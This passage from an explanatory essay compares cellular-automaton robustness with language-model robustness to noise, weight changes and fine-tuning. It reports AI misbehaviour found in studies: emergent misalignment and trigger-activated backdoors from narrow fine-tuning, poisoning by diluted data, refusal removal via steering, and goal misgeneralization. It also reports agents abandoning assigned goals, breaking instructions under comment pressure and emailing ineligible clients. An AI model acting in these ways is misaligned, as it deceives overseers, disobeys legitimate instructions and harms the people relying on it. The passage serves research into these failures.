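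A change to Life's own rule is much harder to contain. The metapixel's circuits run on gliders, which depend on ten of the 18 entries in that rule. Changing any one of those ten would disable the circuits, whatever rule the eaters encode.

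## Changing the activations, the input and the weights of a trained network

The eaters in a metapixel's slots are ordinary live cells, yet they hold a rule. A trained network's weights have a similar double role. They are stored numbers, like any other data in a computer, but they also determine how the activations change. We can therefore map a network onto an automaton in two ways:

- **Weights as rule.** The activations and the text in the model's context are the state, and the weights are the rule.
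- **Weights as state.** The weights are part of the agent, together with the activations. The rule is the program that does the multiplying and adding, along with the hardware that runs it.

Treating a network's weights as the counterpart of Life's rule suits ordinary use, in which the weights stay fixed. But a glider exists entirely in the state of its grid, and nothing in Life's rule is specific to gliders, whereas a network's tendencies to respond in certain ways are in its weights. Clearing the grid therefore removes the glider, while clearing a model's activations between two conversations doesn't change how it behaves.

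"Robust to a rule change" therefore means different things for a glider and a language model. A glider that persists under a new rule has survived a change in the laws of its world, while a language model that behaves the same after a change to its weights has survived something closer to brain surgery. If we treat the weights as state, the counterpart of altering Life's rule is altering the program that runs the model or the program's arithmetic, for instance by changing how many decimal places it keeps. A change of that kind was enough to destroy Scutium, a pattern in Lenia.

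Even with fixed weights, an ordinary language model isn't quite an automaton. Its layers have separate weights, and each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The function *g* differs from layer to layer, so the rule changes at every step of the calculation. The sequence repeats only when the model produces its next token (a word or part of one).

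Training adds a level that a plain automaton lacks, because nothing in Life rewrites Life's rule:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k;\,D_k).$$

Here θ is the weights, *D* is the examples used at step *k*, *L* is the error on them and η is the step size. In this formula the weights are the state and the training procedure is the rule. Neural cellular automata have this level too, but only during training.

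### Noise in the activations

Trained language models ignore many small changes to their activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They recorded the activations *A* and *B* that the two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. Then they fed the model blends of the two,

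$$A + \alpha(B - A),$$

and measured how the output changed as α went from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the output barely moved near either end and jumped in between. In networks with random, untrained weights it changed almost in a straight line. The jumps became sharper as training went on, and sharper in larger models, up to seven billion weights.

These stable regions resemble basins of attraction, but a flat response alone doesn't show that anything returns to a target, because the network might carry the difference along without using it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers better evidence of a return. It tracked an injected vector through the later layers and found that the vector faded exponentially, while the residual stream turned back towards its undisturbed direction.

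Recovery of this kind needs enough remaining layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the activations to distant points. They came back fairly reliably when moved in the middle layers, but often ended far from their usual path when moved at the second-to-last layer. The pole-balancing automaton had a similar problem when damage came just before its outputs were read.

The direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations towards directions that represent a single concept, such as wealth or gender, and towards mixtures of two concepts. They measured how far they could rotate the activations before the output changed substantially, and summarised the results with an exponent *p*. If *p* is 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters, but if *p* is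 larger, the activations must be rotated further towards a mixture than towards a single concept to have the same effect.

The measured values of *p* were about 2.3 for concept directions across six models, and about 2 for random ones. This fits a theory that networks which pack many concepts into few dimensions must clean up the interference between them. But the difference is modest. For wealth and gender in one model, *p* was 2.4, so an even mixture of two equally potent directions needs a disturbance only about 6% larger than either direction alone.

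#### Looped models

Some language models apply one block of layers repeatedly before producing each token, which brings them much closer to an automaton. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested eight of them. Five are "carry loops", in which the prompt enters once and afterwards survives only in the state, so that

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t).$$

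The other three are "re-read loops", which start from random numbers and receive the prompt again at every pass.

The experimenters added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. The carry loops produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. The re-read loops kept their usual rates of fluent answers and refusals even when the noise was fifty times as large, although the wording often changed.

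Training explains much of this difference. A re-read loop learns to reach its answer from random starting points, as the lizard's rule learned to repair damaged lizards. The re-read loop also has less to repair, because the noise never changes the prompt. A glider has no outside copy of what it needs, so comparing it with the carry loop is fairer.

At noise twice the size of the state, one carry model, Ouro-1.4B, still wrote fluent text but refused only 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. Much of the damage was to the model's record of what the user had asked, so the drop isn't clear evidence that safety training fails before competence does. Of the 73 answers that changed from a refusal to something else, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began a chain of reasoning that never reached an answer. Two related models refused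 more often under the same noise.

Persistence can also favour the wrong answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied activations between runs that gave correct and false answers to the same prompts. Copying from a false run into a correct one made the answer false equally often at any step. Copying in the other direction corrected 29.2% of false runs at the first step but only 12.5% by the third, and copying over four steps corrected 33.3%. If correct and false answers occupy two basins, the false basin was harder to leave.

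### Steering, and recovery through the text

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to change what a model writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, they asked about probability while steering the model towards human body positions. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

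Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with words such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, compared with under 1% for each of four smaller models. No restarts appeared in 7,892 trials without steering. The count excludes any recovery that the model didn't announce.

This activation change is unusual because the experimenters added the same vector at every token the model generated, so the model had to recover while the disturbance continued. Adding a constant to a layer's output has the same effect as changing a constant inside the layer. If the weights correspond to the automaton's rule, steering is therefore a temporary perturbation of that rule, even though the stored weights don't change.

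To find out what prompted the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and then succeeded about 95% of the time. With steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and then succeeded about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without a separate monitor of the activations. Recovery from a bad input can still be limited, since the unsteered model usually carried on without an explicit restart.

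Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 with no opening supplied and 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected text. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. On-topic text in the context accounts for roughly half of the improvement after a restart, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised its rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they succeeded no more often than before, which suggests that a model can learn to announce a correction without getting better at making one.

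Much of this recovery happens through the record. The off-topic text helps cause its own correction, much as the glider's debris helps the eater repair itself. However, the eater's repair depends on the arrangement of a few cells, while the model's depends on the meaning of the text.

The input can also do the work of a weight change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, consider the embedding layer, which turns words into activations. If *W* is its table of weights and *x* the input, then

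$$(W + \delta_W)\,x = W(x + \delta_x) \quad\text{whenever}\quad W\delta_x = \delta_W x.$$

For the networks they discuss, some change δ to the input always satisfies the condition. A harmful change to these weights therefore has a matching harmful change to the input, much as an obstacle in Hamon's experiments could count as state or as rule. The matching input need not correspond to any words, so a user might not be able to type it.

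### One weight among billions

Changing one entry in Life's rule table destroys the block, while changing another has no effect on it. The weights of a trained network also differ in importance, and the contrast is far more extreme. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero reduced its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.11% to 35.14%, close to guessing. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left accuracy at 69.22%.

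They call such a number a super weight, and found at most six in any model they examined. In an early layer, the super weight produces one enormous activation that persists through all the later layers. Among other things, this keeps the model from favoring common words such as "the" over meaningful ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model chose "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", with a probability of 9%. Restoring only the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation can't be the whole mechanism.

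*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) later confirmed the effect but not its generality. Removing the published super weights from each of five models caused its ability to predict text to collapse. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily important.

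Architecture may matter too. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing three particular subnetworks makes one such model collapse, while removing random ones does much less harm. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, traced the weakness in a Qwen3 model to single weights inside those three subnetworks, but found no super weights in three other mixtures of experts. Wesel's results come from a small sample on a company blog, and the method could have missed super weights elsewhere in the networks.

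Most weights matter far less. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that pruned 30% to 50% of a language model's weights, setting them to zero without retraining, before its performance fell sharply. Researchers also commonly test rounding, because developers store weights at lower precision to save memory. Yu and colleagues found that even a very simple rounding method worked much better if they left the super weight unrounded.

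Further training can largely compensate for the loss of a super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* deleted one from a small model and then trained a patch that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch achieved a similar result in a different way, without restoring the old value.

### Random noise and a chosen direction

Chen and colleagues changed all the weights together. They moved each model along a direction δ in the space of its weights and recorded its benchmark score *S* at each distance:

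$$S(\theta + \alpha\,\delta).$$

When δ was random, scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. This stable region, or basin, was wider in larger models. At one noise level, Chen and colleagues were 99% confident that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score of a seven-billion-weight model unchanged. But a very short move in the most damaging direction they could find ruined every ability they measured.

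Geometry makes this contrast less surprising. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random step typically has about 1/√*d* of its length along any one chosen direction. With seven billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. Large random changes can therefore move the weights very little in the direction that would do harm, while a deliberate change can lie entirely in that direction.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that safety has its own basin, using two safety datasets and two ways of judging the answers. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety drops almost all at once at the edge of the basin. A model's good behaviour after moderate weight noise is therefore weak evidence of how close it is to the edge.

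The floor of the basin may be less flat than average scores suggest. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a higher proportion of these changes improved performance on a given task. The improved models were usually better at one task and worse at others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) searched in the same way for changes that improved performance on school mathematics, and found some for 12 of the 18 models it tried.

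Part of the gain may depend little on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) added a fixed random bias to a model's output scores without changing its weights. Selecting the best variants and combining their answers by vote raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes. Gan and Isola also attribute some of their improvement to better-formatted answers. Whatever the source of the gain, noise that leaves a model competent can still change which tasks it does best.

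### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. If the weights are treated as the counterpart of a cellular automaton's rule, fine-tuning perturbs that rule, but in a direction chosen to reduce error rather than at random. It can affect the model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity,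 and others gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Training on code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code for educational purposes. In the educational version, described in the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learns to write insecure code, but as a reasonable response to a request. What the model generalizes from insecure code therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever supplies it.

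The original paper also reports a version in which the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a specific trigger. The resulting models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested them without it would have concluded that the fine-tuning had not changed their behavior.

#### Harmless alone, harmful when diluted

A set of training examples has no fixed effect of its own. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The same model, without the instruction, produced ordinary lists for other users. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of these lists.

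A copy trained only on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, a copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't. Training longer on Michael's lists alone had no effect, and using twenty times as many produced at most 4% German answers. In another series, with 30,000 lists in total, the effect peaked when 30% were Michael's and disappeared when all were.

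Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, which a toy example can illustrate. Let the number-list task be a strong feature with value 3, and the name Michael a weak one with value 1. The network learns weights *u* and *v* for them. For Michael's lists it needs

$$3u + v = 1,$$

where 1 stands for the German trait. Many pairs of weights would do, but training tends to favour small ones, and the smallest are *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1. In a conversation that has nothing to do with number lists, the name then contributes only 0.1. The ordinary lists add the requirement that 3*u* = 0, because they have the task without the trait. Now *u* must be 0 and *v* must be 1, so the name alone brings out the whole trait.

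The effect also appeared in an experiment where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a task's test, under an instruction that openly asked it to care only about passing. Developers use such instructions to tie the bad behaviour to the request, so that it won't appear elsewhere. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the same instruction, about as many as before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%, with no increase under a normal instruction.

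Here a harmless addition completes the damage, whereas cutting links between cells in Life offset some of the damage from random updating.

### Why competence can survive

Betley's model could presumably write secure code before fine-tuning, and its training data had included plenty of insecure code. Fine-tuning could therefore fit the new examples by changing which kind of code the model wrote, without removing its ability to write secure code or adding much to its ability to write insecure code.

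Such a choice can depend on something small. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work that found a single direction in a model's activations that governs refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples for only ten steps, it learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". Its safety collapsed, but its scores on the other benchmarks stayed intact.

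Fine-tuning tends to produce this kind of change because it alters the weights only as far as the new examples require. Training on harmful requests, for example, does not reward the model for forgetting arithmetic. The same reasoning suggests why training on a narrow task might change behaviour on other tasks. If one internal change makes the model behave badly in many situations, strengthening it may be an easier way to produce flawed code than learning a habit specific to code.

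Some evidence supports this account. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that they shifted in broadly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) extracted a single direction for honesty from an aligned model. Steering an emergently misaligned model along that direction restored its honesty, which suggests that fine-tuning had not removed the capacity for honest answers.

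*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* argues, however, that safety doesn't occupy a separate linear part of the weights. It notes that freezing the weights that seem responsible for safety doesn't reliably protect it during fine-tuning. A behaviour can depend on one direction in the activations even if many weights help to produce that direction. A directed change doesn't always preserve competence, as the search for the most damaging direction shows.

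A glider has no clear equivalent of this outcome. It has no unused abilities and no mechanism for selecting among them, so a change to its rule either leaves it moving or breaks it up. The metapixel is a better comparison, because moving an eater to another slot gives the larger grid a different rule while the circuits keep running.

Even this comparison has a gap. Someone can read a metapixel's rule from its slots, whereas nobody can yet read off a language model's weights what it will do in every situation. Misaligned answers to a fifth of a set of questions show a broad change in behaviour, but they don't establish that the model has acquired one new goal. (A model's goals can also drift under pressure from the text in its context, without any change to its weights.)

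### The match at each level

| What someone changes | Nearest counterpart in an automaton | Typical outcome | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, once | Flipping some of a pattern's cells | Small changes fade or have little effect; large ones alter the answer or break the text | Fairly good, especially for carry loops; other models have different rules at each layer |
| Activations, by the same amount at every token | Adding a constant to every update | The answer usually stays off-topic; a large model occasionally restarts and improves | Partial, because the model recovers by reading its own text |
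| Text in the context | Placing debris near a pattern | The model often continues in the same vein but sometimes corrects itself | Partial, because the effect depends on what the text means |
| One weight | Changing one entry in Life's rule table | Usually no visible effect, but collapse for a few super weights | Good in form; a network has billions of entries instead of 18 |
| All weights, at random | Slightly changing Lenia's kernel and growth function | Average scores hold up to an edge and then collapse, though particular skills may shift earlier | Fair for smooth automata, poor for Life |
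| Weights, by fine-tuning | Moving the eaters in a metapixel | Conduct can change widely while most competence remains | Poor for a glider, better for a metapixel |
| The mixture of training data | None in a plain automaton; the training of a neural cellular automaton comes closest | The effect of some examples depends on the others | No match for a glider or a Lenia creature under a fixed rule |

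## Random local noise and structured deployment shift

Large random changes to a language model's weights can leave its behaviour intact, while a very small change in the worst direction ruins it. A system's robustness therefore depends on how the perturbations are distributed. This matters for the fourth premise of a transfer claim, that agents in use meet disturbances like the ones tested.

### Robustness as an average

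Suppose that a system keeps the property we care about with probability *s*(*d*) after a disturbance *d*. If *D*(*d*) is the probability that this disturbance occurs, then the system's robustness under the perturbation distribution *D* is

$$R_D = \sum_d D(d)\,s(d).$$

Robustness is the average survival rate across disturbances, weighted by how often each occurs. The invented figures below describe one system in two settings.

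| Disturbance | Chance of surviving it | Share of cases in the laboratory | Share of cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated fault | 100% | 98.5% | 2% |
| A cluster of faults | 50% | 1% | 6% |
| A fault at the weakest point | 0% | 0.5% | 92% |
| **Robustness** | | **99%** | **5%** |

The system is the same in both settings. The laboratory figure is correct, but it barely reflects the zero in the third row, because 1,000 tests would include only about five faults of that kind.

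Most of the laboratory cases involve random local noise, meaning small changes that occur independently of one another and are unrelated to how the system works. Many results on cellular automata concern similar disturbances. Gács's theorem requires large coordinated faults to be extremely rare, and Beer, in a much harsher test of the glider, weighted every combination of surrounding cells equally.

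Deployment shift differs from random local noise. If a company connects an agent to an email account, and the agent never handled email in training, the change affects many tasks at once and lasts as long as the account stays connected. The agent also interprets the messages and may act on them, and some may come from someone trying to mislead it.

A disturbance can have a much larger effect if its direction persists, even when each push is no stronger. A hundred equal pushes in independent random directions typically leave an object about ten push-lengths from where it started, because they partly cancel out, while a hundred in the same direction leave it a hundred push-lengths away.

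### Why random noise is so much weaker

A linear classifier shows how large the gap between random and deliberate changes can be. Its input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight in *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b* to get the score *w*·*x* + *b*. It assigns inputs to one of two classes depending on whether the score is positive or negative, so the boundary between the classes is where the score is zero.

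The shortest way to the boundary is straight towards it, along the direction of *w*. The distance is

$$r = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Now move the input along a random line instead. Let *v* be a random direction of length 1, and let *u* be the direction of *w*, also with length 1. Only the part of the movement that lies along *u* changes the score, so the input reaches the boundary after a distance

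$$|t| = \frac{r}{|u\cdot v|}.$$

As with random changes to a model's weights, the part of *v* along *u* is typically about 1/√*d*. The squares of *v*'s *d* perpendicular components add up to 1 and no direction is special, so each square is 1/*d* on average. This gives

$$|t| \approx \sqrt{d}\;r.$$

At *d* = 10,000, random noise must be about 100 times as large as the worst-case change to have the same effect. For example, a worst-case change to an image of 100 by 100 pixels might alter each pixel by 1% of the range from black to white, which a person might not notice. Random noise would have to alter a typical pixel by about the whole range to match its effect.

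*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a gap of this kind in a worked example. As the number of dimensions grew, the worst-case change stayed the same size, but the noise the classifier could withstand increased. At 2,500 dimensions, that noise was at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change.

An opponent can do damage while controlling only some directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an opponent who can pick the most damaging direction within *m* randomly chosen dimensions. The factor falls from √*d* to about √(*d*/*m*). With 100 dimensions out of 10,000, the opponent needs a change only ten times as large as the worst case, instead of 100 times.

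#### Where the derivation stops

The derivation assumes a flat boundary, but a deep network's boundary can curve. If it formed a sphere centered on the input, every direction would reach it at the same distance, and random noise would be as dangerous as a chosen change. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √*d* result still holds approximately if the boundary is flat enough, but their condition becomes stricter as *d* grows. At 10,000 dimensions, the boundary must curve no more sharply than a sphere with a radius 50,000 times the input's distance to the boundary. They report that their estimates were nevertheless very accurate for the deep image networks they tested.

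The result also assumes that an input can move by any amount in any direction. This is roughly true of pixels and of a language model's activations, but a user can change a prompt only by changing its characters or words.

In the Game of Life, a cell either flips or doesn't, so we count flips instead of measuring distances. A block has 28 cells whose flip would change it into something else, and an opponent who can choose the cell needs only one flip. On a board with 10,000 cells, flipping one random cell at a time and letting the board settle after each flip takes about 357 flips on average. That average grows in proportion to the number of cells on the board, not its square root. If the random flips are confined to the 36 cells close enough to affect the block, the average falls to about 1.3, which makes random flips almost as dangerous as chosen ones.

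### Whether one kind of robustness predicts the other

Whatever makes a system robust to random noise could also protect it from other changes. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on image classifiers.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. For the synthetic shifts, software altered the images, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial snow. The natural shifts used unaltered pictures, such as a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set.

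A model that is better at ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones too, so Taori and colleagues separated accuracy from robustness. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \beta(\text{accuracy on ordinary images}).$$

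Robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are small changes chosen to cause errors. Training on much more varied data helped most with natural shifts, but only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

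Models trained against adversarial attacks were a partial exception. They had higher effective robustness to the small differences between neighbouring video frames, which resemble the changes used in their training. But they were so much less accurate overall that ordinary models usually still did better on those frames.

#### What researchers have found since

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, was far more robust to many natural distribution shifts than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the kind of data used for training, since changing only the amount doesn't affect effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) finds that CLIP's advantage disappears once the measure accounts for its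 different training data.

Experiments that vary the training data support this explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained only on natural photographs with models also trained on renditions, such as drawings. The models trained only on photographs lost much of CLIP's advantage on renditions and sketches, but their robustness to new photographs barely changed.

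A disturbance may therefore be familiar to one model and new to another. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain the blur, noise and compression faults that researchers used to treat as unfamiliar. They designed six stranger distortions, one of which rebuilds an image as a mosaic of other pictures. Nine models that had scored fairly similarly on older tests differed much more on the new one. The best models still matched or beat the best human participants, so trained networks can sometimes handle unfamiliar distortions well.

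Models aren't necessarily robust to familiar changes either. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. The edits noticeably altered the lists of numbers the models use to represent images, and could make classifiers that rely on those numbers less accurate.

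The strongest evidence on the other side comes from models that label every pixel in a street scene. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a correlation of 0.759 between average performance under synthetic corruption and performance in real bad weather or darkness. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

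This contradicts Taori and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw performance. A model that is better overall does well on both tests, and effective robustness removes that effect. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) again finds that the ranking of training methods under natural shifts does not hold under synthetic corruption, though it tested only one trained model for two of the methods.

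The image results are discouraging for claims of transfer. Even within one kind of system doing one task, robustness to one family of disturbances does not reliably predict robustness to another. Applying a result about a pattern in a grid to a language model requires generalizing across kinds of system as well as families of disturbances.

### Running past the coin

An image classifier fails by giving a wrong label, but an agent can also keep its skill and pursue the wrong outcome, as Flint's robot with the flipped sign did.

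*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

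This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one training rewarded. In a capability failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck. A test that measured only how often the agent completed a level alive would have missed the problem.

The training levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the end. Placing it randomly in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with less random placement. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

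Training sometimes leaves the intended goal open. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice fits the training, because the target's colour and shape had always appeared together.

#### How a rare case escapes training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why an agent can score well on average while pursuing the wrong goal. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal (reaching the end of the level) can lead to a substantially worse result than pursuing the true goal (getting the coin). Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment.

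Suppose the reward for each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training stops once an agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, this agent can pass with the wrong goal when α is at most ε. With α at 1% and β at 95%, an agent that gets full reward on ordinary levels and none on distinguishing levels scores 99% in training and 5% in deployment, as in the invented table.

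They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, a shortfall they call regret. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is not in its usual place, so training concentrates on those levels. If training brings the worst-case regret below ε, the agent's average loss is below ε under any mixture of the same levels.

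In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind produced goal misgeneralization less often than ordinary training, but didn't always prevent it. The guarantee also requires that designers can create the distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour in them. It doesn't cover situations outside the space of levels.

An agent may also learn from new situations without being told the right answer. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It received no information about reward there, but it correctly generalised to the coin. This is encouraging, but this agent could adapt to the shift, while Langosco's agents had finished training before they encountered the new levels.

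### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from written instructions, and anything it reads later can weaken their influence on what it does. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, their term for an agent's departure from its assigned goal over a long task.

Each agent managed a simulated portfolio of shares and was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. No share served both goals. In one experiment the agent also received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the proportion of the budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

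All four models tested drifted. When the instructions stated only that the goal was profit, scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to reduce emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Instructions to ignore the competing goal almost eliminated the drift.

Stronger instructions were not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its final goal after 64 rounds on the temporary one, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents were generally worse at selling the shares they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

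To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier rounds with a single token repeated to the same length. This caused much less drift, so the distance between the instructions and the later decisions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of rounds. The agent may have continued the pattern because the strings appeared where its replies should have been. Arike and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence, because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

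#### Later models and less obvious pressure

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the original test with several newer models from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 rounds.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted direct pressure, but they often drifted when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving each model a 30-round record in which GPT-4o mini had gradually abandoned the profit goal, then letting the model trade for ten more rounds. In all the share-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient.

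Some of this may be a failure to act on the goal rather than a change of goal. After a long temporary phase, most models recognised that they should now maximise profit and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell their old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings.

A model's ability to put its original instructions above a user's didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well when the two sets of instructions openly conflicted, but it drifted easily when given another agent's record. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user in those conflicts, but resisted drift better in several other settings.

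Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, moved the test to software projects. A coding agent had to complete 12 tasks under a standing instruction, while comments in the code argued against it. In one experiment, the instruction was to favour speed over an extra security check, and the comments stressed security. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

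The same model had held to its goal in Menon's test of direct pressure, and even when it inherited GPT-4o mini's record. In the coding test, the pressure matched a value the model apparently already had. One could defend its choice as caution, but Saebo and colleagues point out that someone with access to the code could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey legitimate instructions.

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated an agent under ordinary workplace pressure at a Hong Kong investment firm. The agent had to email a quarterly report to eligible clients, and only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts qualified. A manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages about the small number of recipients but never authorised the agent to contact anyone else.

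The agent emailed people who didn't qualify in four of 15 runs when its instructions listed the conditions for eligibility. When the instructions described its job only in general terms, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and contacted 220 people in one of the 15. The second result shows how much an agent's apparent reliability can depend on a sentence in its instructions, but it isn't really drift, since nobody had given the agent the conditions.

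Counting the emails also understates the effect of the pressure, because the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, even with the conditions in its instructions. Which condition it relaxed depended on the firm's records. It ignored the type of investor with one set of contacts and consent to marketing with another, so a test at one firm might miss how the same agent would fail at another.

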